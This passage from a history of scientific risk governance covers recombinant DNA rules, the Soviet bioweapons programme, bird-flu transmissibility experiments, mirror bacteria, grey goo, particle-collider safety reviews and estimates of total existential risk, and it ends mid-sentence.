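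The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After about 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules plus some of their own, such as monitoring whether organisms escaped. Talbot describes these as "a few added restrictions", whereas Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, call the requirements significantly stricter. In February 1977 the council made the recommendations law. It rejected an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 research by six votes to five.

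Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, wrote that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and evolutionary theory rather than on data. Nobody was collecting the evidence, so the board also asked for a national register of people doing the research, which would let doctors look for illnesses that took years to appear.

### Why the controls were relaxed

In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached the floor of either house. The NIH then loosened its rules in stages, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. A general revision in December 1978 lowered the containment required for most experiments. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 altogether. By April 1982 most of the original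 restrictions had gone, though the guidelines were still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Supporters of the change said the evidence had improved. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics. Such a germ has to survive in the gut, cling to its lining, resist the body's defences and spread to the next person. K-12 had lost several of these abilities during fifty years in laboratories, and one added gene would not bring them back.

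Another discovery that year reduced fear about animal genes. Richard Roberts and Philip Sharp, who had both been at Asilomar, found that stretches of unused DNA can interrupt a gene. Animal cells cut these stretches out of their working copy of the gene before making a protein, but bacteria cannot. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore less likely to make *E. coli* produce something harmful than the Asilomar panels had thought.

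Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the feared accident directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a small risk should show up. Their team put the complete DNA of the virus into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. A companion study of the viral DNA alone, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a mouse, but mice that swallowed whole micrograms did not become infected. This was reassuring about the risk to a laboratory worker who swallowed a few bacteria.

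The results were less reassuring when the team packed two copies of the viral DNA end to end inside a virus that infects bacteria. Injecting mice with this virus infected some of them, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. Their criticism was reasonable, since tests of one virus in one strain of bacteria could not represent everything that biologists might splice.

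Susan Wright, a historian of science, thinks the evidence mattered less than who stood to gain. For *Molecular Politics* (1994), she used government archives and interviews to compare American and British policy. She states her conclusion most directly in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), where she argues that pressure from governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the issue, rather than the resolution of technical problems. Biologists wanted to run their own affairs, and by the late 1970s they and their governments also feared losing a new industry to foreign rivals. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

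The dates partly support Wright. The NIH proposed its programme for measuring the risks in April 1979, four months after the first big relaxation of the rules. The question had also narrowed. The Falmouth specialists agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but that did not rule out harm to an individual worker or the transfer of new genes from K-12 to tougher bacteria. Reports of the meeting often left out this distinction. In Britain, scientists had the same evidence, but the advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory staff. British policy diverged from American policy for about two years, then realigned with it as worries about competitiveness grew.

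However, Wright's thesis does not explain everything. Biologists had wanted freedom from outside control since before Asilomar, so that wish alone cannot explain why the rules loosened in 1978 rather than 1976. The exemptions also followed the evidence fairly closely, with the most generous going to K-12, the best-studied organism. And in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory, although two prominent scientists had proposed making them voluntary. The historians on both sides were not neutral, since Talbot and Fredrickson had helped run the system they describe, and Wright had raised the alarm about the research at her own university, Michigan, in 1976.

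The evidence probably explains why biologists stopped fearing an epidemic of K-12, and relaxing the rules for that strain was not optimistic. Competition and the wish for autonomy better explain why the NIH later relaxed the rules for other organisms, which it knew less about, and why Congress let private companies comply voluntarily.

Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms in ten years with no demonstrated hazard. If that amounts to roughly 10,000 laboratory-years, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates of harm above about 3 in 10,000 per laboratory per year. Four more decades of far heavier use have pushed that limit much lower. But the record covers only harms that somebody would have noticed. Without the register that the Cambridge board wanted, a few extra cancers among technicians might have escaped attention. The record also provides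 little evidence about the experiments that scientists avoided.

The record does not show that the moratorium was a mistake, either. Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents, because the participants could not have known there would be none. The evidence in 1974 was thin, as the signatories said, and the pause held up a limited set of experiments for about seven months.

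### The Soviet biological weapons programme

At the end of the Asilomar meeting, a spokesman for the Soviet delegation said that the scientific community could still be united in a politically divided world. By then his government had secretly begun expanding its biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provides no inspectors. The United States had renounced its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes. Together with military laboratories, these institutes employed tens of thousands of people at the programme's height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Former members of the programme have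 said that they also engineered dangerous bacteria to resist antibiotics, which the Berg letter had asked scientists not to risk creating even by accident.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western experts found this plausible. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on biological weapons to its guidelines but, Johnson reports, decided against it because the 1972 convention already covered the subject. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

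Fear of falling behind helped drive the programme. Soviet leaders seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded them that Western advances in genetics could produce new weapons. American officials had made a similar assumption about Germany in 1942 and about Soviet missiles in 1958. Spy satellites corrected the one about missiles, but the Soviets had no equivalent to correct theirs. Nor could other countries monitor the convention from abroad, as they could the 1963 test ban, because a tank growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine. Rivalry does not fully explain the Soviet decision, though, since the United States was part of the same rivalry and had concluded that it could do without germ weapons, partly because it had nuclear ones.

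### Making bird flu spread between mammals

Berg and his colleagues had called for a halt before most of the worrying experiments took place, but the argument in 2011 started after two laboratories had finished theirs. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were studying H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The true death rate was probably lower, because mild cases are easily missed, but the virus was plainly dangerous. It rarely spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily.

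Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and passed the virus from one ferret to the next ten times. By the end, the virus could travel through the air between cages. Kawaoka put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, with a similar result. Both argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for. Their critics replied that the most likely source of a pandemic with such a virus was now a laboratory accident or someone following the published methods.

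An American advisory board asked the journals in December 2011 to leave out the methods. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing that Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air. The journals then published both papers in full.

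In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

By then epidemiologists and virologists were arguing over numbers. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby took the infection rate recorded in American high-containment laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. That gives

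0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001,

or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and many other safeguards. Once he had allowed for all of them, he expected a worker to catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

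Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to a very careful one. But his figure is at least three million times lower than his critics' lowest estimate. It also assumes that every safeguard works independently of the others, which was not true at Browns Ferry. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he had overlooked something important would matter far more than the risk he calculated. The critics' estimate was rough, but they based it on actual accidents.

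The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals instead. The panel examined only a handful. After 2020 the dispute also involved the unresolved question of whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a stricter policy, and ended funding for such work in countries including China. The order gave officials 120 days, and the deadline passed in September without a new policy. Like the 1976 guidelines, these measures worked mainly through federal funding, so laboratories that took none had less reason to comply.

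### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Its chemistry should work just as well, since every part would be reversed, but its molecules would not fit properly with those of other living things.

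Immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium because its molecules have the reverse shape of natural ones. Many immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules on the bacteria's surface. Other cells cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps start the production of antibodies, but their enzymes can barely cut mirror proteins. In 1993 Howard Dintzis and colleagues injected mice with the natural and mirror forms of a small protein, and only the natural form provoked antibodies. Most of the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria would also have trouble attacking or digesting mirror ones.

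Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and doing so would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, backed by a technical report of about 300 pages. Some had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had dropped her project. The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which can make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

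Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, considered a living mirror cell very distant and worried that restrictions would spread to useful chemistry. Other sceptics suspect that a mirror bacterium would starve, because it could not use most natural sugars and proteins. The warning had already addressed this objection. Some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, and a photosynthetic one could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. But the obvious way to find out how fast such an organism would grow inside an animal is to build one, so for now any estimate is a guess.

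In 2025 scientists discussed mirror bacteria at meetings in Paris and Manchester. Most agreed that nobody should create one, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Neither the agreement nor the recommendation was legally binding. The hardest question was how close research should come to making a living mirror cell. Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would let chemists make long mirror proteins cheaply but would also be a large step towards a cell.

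Experts rarely advise giving up a technology before it exists. They did so here partly because the possible harm is so large, but probably just as much because little would be lost by stopping. In 1974 many laboratories were eager to start splicing genes, and the flu researchers had finished their work before the public heard of it. No company sells mirror cells, and most of the expected medical benefits would come from mirror molecules. A mirror bacterium would also make a poor weapon for any government that wanted its own population to survive, so states have less reason to race for it than the Soviet Union had with anthrax. However, no one has tested the argument for an early halt, and the 38 scientists may turn out to have been too pessimistic. In that case most biologists would have lost very little by stopping, but Zhu and others who want a mirror ribosome would have lost a good deal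 more, and they are the people still objecting.

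## Nanotechnology and particle colliders, 1986–2008

In 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler raised the worry that machines could copy themselves, which is also the main reason mirror bacteria are alarming. Nobody has ever built the machines he described, and chemists argued about whether they were possible. Physicists faced a more urgent question in 1999, when members of the public asked whether a particle collider that was almost ready to run could destroy the Earth.

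### Molecular assemblers and grey goo

In his book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines far too small to see that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that he expected them to make almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system.

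An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, and the number of assemblers doubles in each, so a single one would become

2^36 ≈ 69 billion.

The replicators Drexler imagined would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials first. In a laboratory they would run out quickly, but he feared one that could feed on plants and soil, as bacteria do, and spread too fast for anyone to stop. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

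Grey goo would need energy and give off heat. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take roughly 20 months to consume all life. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the scenario to a much wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans "an endangered species". He thought that small groups might one day misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous, and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

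The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better response. Drexler also thought them inevitable. He argued that the danger made it essential for the United States and its allies to pursue research vigorously, much as Frisch and Peierls had argued about the atomic bomb in 1940.

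### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover fullerenes, a family of cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley became interested in nanotechnology through Drexler's book, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters on 1 December 2003.

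Smalley had made two objections in his article. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, and its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and stay there. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours as they react. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do chemistry without fingers.

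Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that he had in mind a factory rather than a cell, with computers controlling the conveyors and arms that brought molecules together. The arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart.

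In the final letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. The outcome depends on the movements of many atoms at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He expected very few reactions to work reliably. Drexler had cited his own theoretical analysis and other people's computer simulations, but no experiment that had built anything complex in this way.

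Smalley showed that Drexler had much left to prove, but not that assemblers are impossible. Cells already contain molecular machines that help build more cells, so the open question is how far engineered machines could surpass them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such engineered machines would be.

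### Funding and doubt

The two men were also arguing about money. In 2000 the US government had launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large research programme that Smalley had championed. Two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years.

Drexler's supporters claimed that the programme's promoters had a reason to distance it from grey goo, and Smalley's words support them. In a passage that Drexler quoted, Smalley urged people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology and said that the programme should go ahead. An early version of the law included a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for his goal, but the study in the final version covered only molecular self-assembly, a less contentious branch of chemistry. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic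 to Drexler, argued that politicians thought they were paying for his vision rather than for stain-resistant trousers. *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story*, an announcement from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, presented Smalley's letters as a failed defence of national policy.

Many scientists doubted Drexler's chemistry, including some with no stake in the American budget. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible. They considered the prospect too distant for regulators to address. They were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, and advised laboratories and factories to treat these as hazardous until more was known about their health effects.

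Drexler had changed his mind about grey goo by then, though not about assemblers. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a fixed desktop factory, which depends on its owner for power and chemicals, would be more efficient than free-roaming replicators. Someone would therefore have to build a runaway replicator deliberately, which would be difficult. They worried more that molecular manufacturing would produce cheap new weapons and lead to an arms race.

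The doubts about the chemistry were probably sincere, and Smalley's objections were specific enough for Drexler to answer. The funding helps explain why Smalley was so keen to dismiss the danger in public. Drexler also had an interest, since he wanted a coordinated programme to develop assemblers and warned that failing to build them would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Smalley had good reason to think grey goo a remote danger, but he had not shown his stronger claim that there would be "no such monster" as the self-replicating nanobot.

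### Values and public reactions

Most Americans had heard little about nanotechnology. Polls found that those who knew something about it tended to favour it, and some researchers concluded that support would grow as people learned more. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, tested this idea with Paul Slovic and other colleagues in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009.

The researchers questioned about 1,800 Americans. Some received no information before giving their opinion, and the rest first read a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks. The researchers also measured how far each person favoured hierarchy over equality, and individual freedom over the needs of the community.

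People who were given no information about nanotechnology held similar views regardless of their values. Among those who read the same account of it, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom mostly thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while those who favoured equality and community mostly thought the opposite. People who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were also more likely to have heard of nanotechnology already, which may explain the poll results.

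Lennart Sjöberg had complained that Slovic's dread and unknown factors explain little about why one person worries more than another. Kahan's results suggest that values are part of the reason, and that giving people balanced information may not bring their views closer together. But the experiment measured attitudes to nanotechnology in general, and nobody asked the participants how likely they thought grey goo was.

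### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before the collider started up, Walter Wagner asked in a letter in *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. The law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might produce something called a strangelet. Wilczek did not think a strangelet disaster was plausible, but the press took up the idea.

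Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and ordinary matter contains two kinds, "up" and "down". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many "strange" quarks. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues described how a disaster would unfold. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. This would make the strangelet positive, and it would stop growing until it captured enough electrons to become negative again. Its growth would be exponential, and the physicists knew of nothing that would certainly stop it before it had converted the whole Earth.

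This could happen only if strange matter were stable, if small lumps of it, called strangelets, lasted long enough, if they were negatively charged, and if the collider could make one. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. They thought the last especially unlikely because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

They also made a rough calculation from measurements at an older accelerator. Each proton or neutron added to a clump of particles reduces the chance of forming it to about 0.02 of what it was, and each strange quark reduces it to about 0.2. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, so for a strangelet with the mass of 20 particles and 22 strange quarks the chance per collision is roughly

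0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46.

Over ten years RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions, so the total chance would be about 2 × 10^−35.

The reviewers used observational evidence as well as theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. Because both cosmic rays and lunar soil contain iron, about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there at the energies of older accelerators, and none has turned the Moon into strange matter.

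However, cosmic ray collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up in the soil before it could do harm. Gold nuclei are also much rarer than iron nuclei in cosmic rays. The limit on the risk therefore depends on which lunar collisions count as a fair comparison.

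In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz based their safety argument on stars instead. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, and any long-lived strangelets these collisions made would eventually end up in stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. But the argument fails if strangelets last long enough to endanger the Earth but decay before a star can form around them.

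| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: very heavy nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energies | no useful limit | no useful limit |

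A third fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, destroying everything in a bubble that expanded at the speed of light. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had happened close enough to have affected us by now. RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions would add almost nothing to that total.

### How much risk to tolerate

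The last column of the table multiplies each limit by the world population of about six billion. The physicist Adrian Kent used this calculation to criticise the reviews. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers had said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened the limits tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

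Dar and his colleagues had claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled their upper limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Kent thought nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so a limit equivalent to 120 expected deaths should not reassure anyone. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

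For comparison, Kent took a British safety standard for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident killing about five people below one in a million a year. The same standard applied to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10^−22. He admitted the second figure was controversial and his comparison left out the benefits of the research.

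These limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, so a limit of 2 in 100 million is consistent with a true risk of zero. Kent did not dispute the theoretical case for safety, and the reviewers said they had never regarded the limits as central to it. Their conclusion that RHIC was safe was well supported, but their early description of the margins was optimistic. Kent believed that the government had approved the collider partly based on the first version of their review. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

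### Observer selection

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence than it seems that planet-destroying accidents are rare. Even if such accidents were common, any observer would be on a planet that had escaped them. This observation selection effect also makes the absence of past extinctions weak evidence of safety.

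They proposed a way around it. If disasters strike at random, once every *τ* years on average, the chance that a region of space survives for a time *t* is

*e*^(−*t*/*τ*).

If *τ* were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before disaster reached their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that *τ* is more than about 1.1 billion years. They put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion, because the Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely than the collider to cause a disaster.

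Kent found an error, which he described in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A strangelet or black hole can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so a planet that formed late has the same chance as one that formed early of lasting the 4.6 billion years that passed before people appeared on Earth. Its formation date therefore gives no information about *τ*. His objection has less force against the expanding bubble, which would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom had a better argument for strangelets and black holes. The other planets are still there, and people could have survived to notice if one of them, such as Mars, had collapsed.

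### The Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 Wilczek had assumed that gravity between particles was far too weak for an accelerator to make a black hole. Developments in string theory later undermined that assumption, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). If space has extra dimensions, gravity might become strong at very short distances. Some physicists hoped that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would make tiny black holes. They expected the black holes to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s, but nobody had observed this.

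CERN's management commissioned a new safety review from five physicists. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already amounted to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Critics could reply that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made at the LHC might stay.

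The review argued that Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate rests on widely accepted physics, and that by basic quantum mechanics, a black hole that particles can make should also decay back into particles. If black holes were stable anyway, cosmic rays would already have produced them, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, which has come to no harm. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even stable, neutral black holes, which would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet the stars still exist. In versions of the theory where black holes grow too slowly to destroy such stars, they would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

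Ellis and colleagues also concluded that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower density of protons and neutrons. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has produced no sign of black holes or strangelets.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues used the LHC to show why nobody should be that confident. Their formula for the chance of a catastrophe X, where A means that the safety argument is sound, is

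P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety review estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the review's argument is sound. "Probing the Improbable" gives an example in which an estimate of one in a billion becomes a risk of about one in a million once the possibility of error in the argument is included. That possibility accounts for 99.9% of the total, so replacing the one in a billion with Mangano's 10^−40 would hardly change the result.

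The collider reviews contained errors. Jaffe and colleagues calculated how close RHIC would come to making a black hole and got 10^−22, on a scale where 1 means that a black hole forms. The mass and size they used give about 10^−33. The argument from exploding stars takes about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake overall. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect, and their correction itself contained an error.

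None of these errors made a disaster any more likely. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and physicists had several other reasons to think the LHC safe. The formula is hard to apply reliably because its result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would fall from one in a million to about one in a billion.

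Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who uses such a low number must justify it. They calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a serious flaw were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no argument for a figure that low. Their formula is a good reason to reject Mangano's 10^−40, but it does not show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

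### Who should review the risk

The people who understood the colliders best also wanted them to run. Wit Busza, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, led one of RHIC's experiments, and four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. Outsiders could hardly have done the calculations, and the reviewers published them for anyone to check. The Manhattan Project's physicists could not do the same with their work on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But knowing particle physics does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk to impose on everybody else.

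Kent suggested separating the two jobs, with society agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance and experts with no stake in an experiment joining the debate well before it was ready to run. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. This could catch mistakes that colleagues who share assumptions would miss, though a red team needs members who understand the physics and are willing to argue against their own field.

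Courts are poorly placed to check whether physics experiments are safe. Wagner sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the LHC, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the collider's safety. The most effective outside check came from Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who had no official role in the reviews, though CERN had helped to fund his work.

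## Estimates of total existential risk, 1996 to today

Since the 1990s, a few authors have tried to give a single figure for the combined risk from all threats to humanity. The philosopher John Leslie did so in his 1996 book *The End of the World*, Nick Bostrom in his 2002 article on existential risks, and the astronomer Martin Rees in *Our Final Century* in 2003. Nicholas Stern assumed a yearly risk in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, and in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates in *The Precipice*.

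| Source | Probability | Time span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | about 30% | five centuries | human extinction |
| Bostrom, 2002 | at least 25% | no end date | existential catastrophe |
| Rees, 2003 | at least 50% | to 2100 | end of our present civilisation |
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% a year (about 9.5% a century) | each year | human extinction |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 19% (median) | to 2100 | human extinction |
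| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 | 100 years | existential catastrophe |

Almost no two rows describe the same outcome over the same period, and even specialists confuse them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, treat Rees's figure as an estimate of extinction, although he was writing about civilisation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, although his estimate also included permanent collapse and ran to about 2120.

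### Where the numbers came from

Leslie relied partly on the doomsday argument, a piece of statistical reasoning about our place in history. Imagine numbering everyone who will ever live in order of birth. If your own number is as good as random, there is only a 5% chance that it falls in the first 5%. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so with 95% confidence the total will be no more than

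100 billion / 0.05 = 2 trillion.

At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the remaining 1.9 trillion people would be born within about 15,000 years. Leslie arrived at his 30% less directly. He first reviewed the known hazards, then used the argument as a reason to raise whatever probability of early extinction they suggested.

An obvious objection is that the first billion people could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no more than 20 billion would ever live. Defenders reply that very few people are born that early, so most of those who use the argument will be right. But its users disagree on the answer. Beard and colleagues found one version that gives humanity a less than 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another that gives it a 20% chance of dying out within a century.

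Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put total existential risk below 25% and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and showed no calculation. He was not trying to measure the risk, and neither were Rees, who was issuing a warning, and Stern, who needed a discount rate.

The Oxford survey was an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 included 5% from AI and 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler had been warning about. Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should treat the results cautiously because there were likely biases in both directions.

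Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Removing AI would lower his total from 1 in 6 to about 7%. His figures allow for the efforts that people would probably make to reduce the risks.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that gave a probability for some existential hazard. In 45% of them the number rested at least partly on somebody's opinion, and this was true of every source on AI. They rated the methods informally on four criteria. Some of their ratings were:

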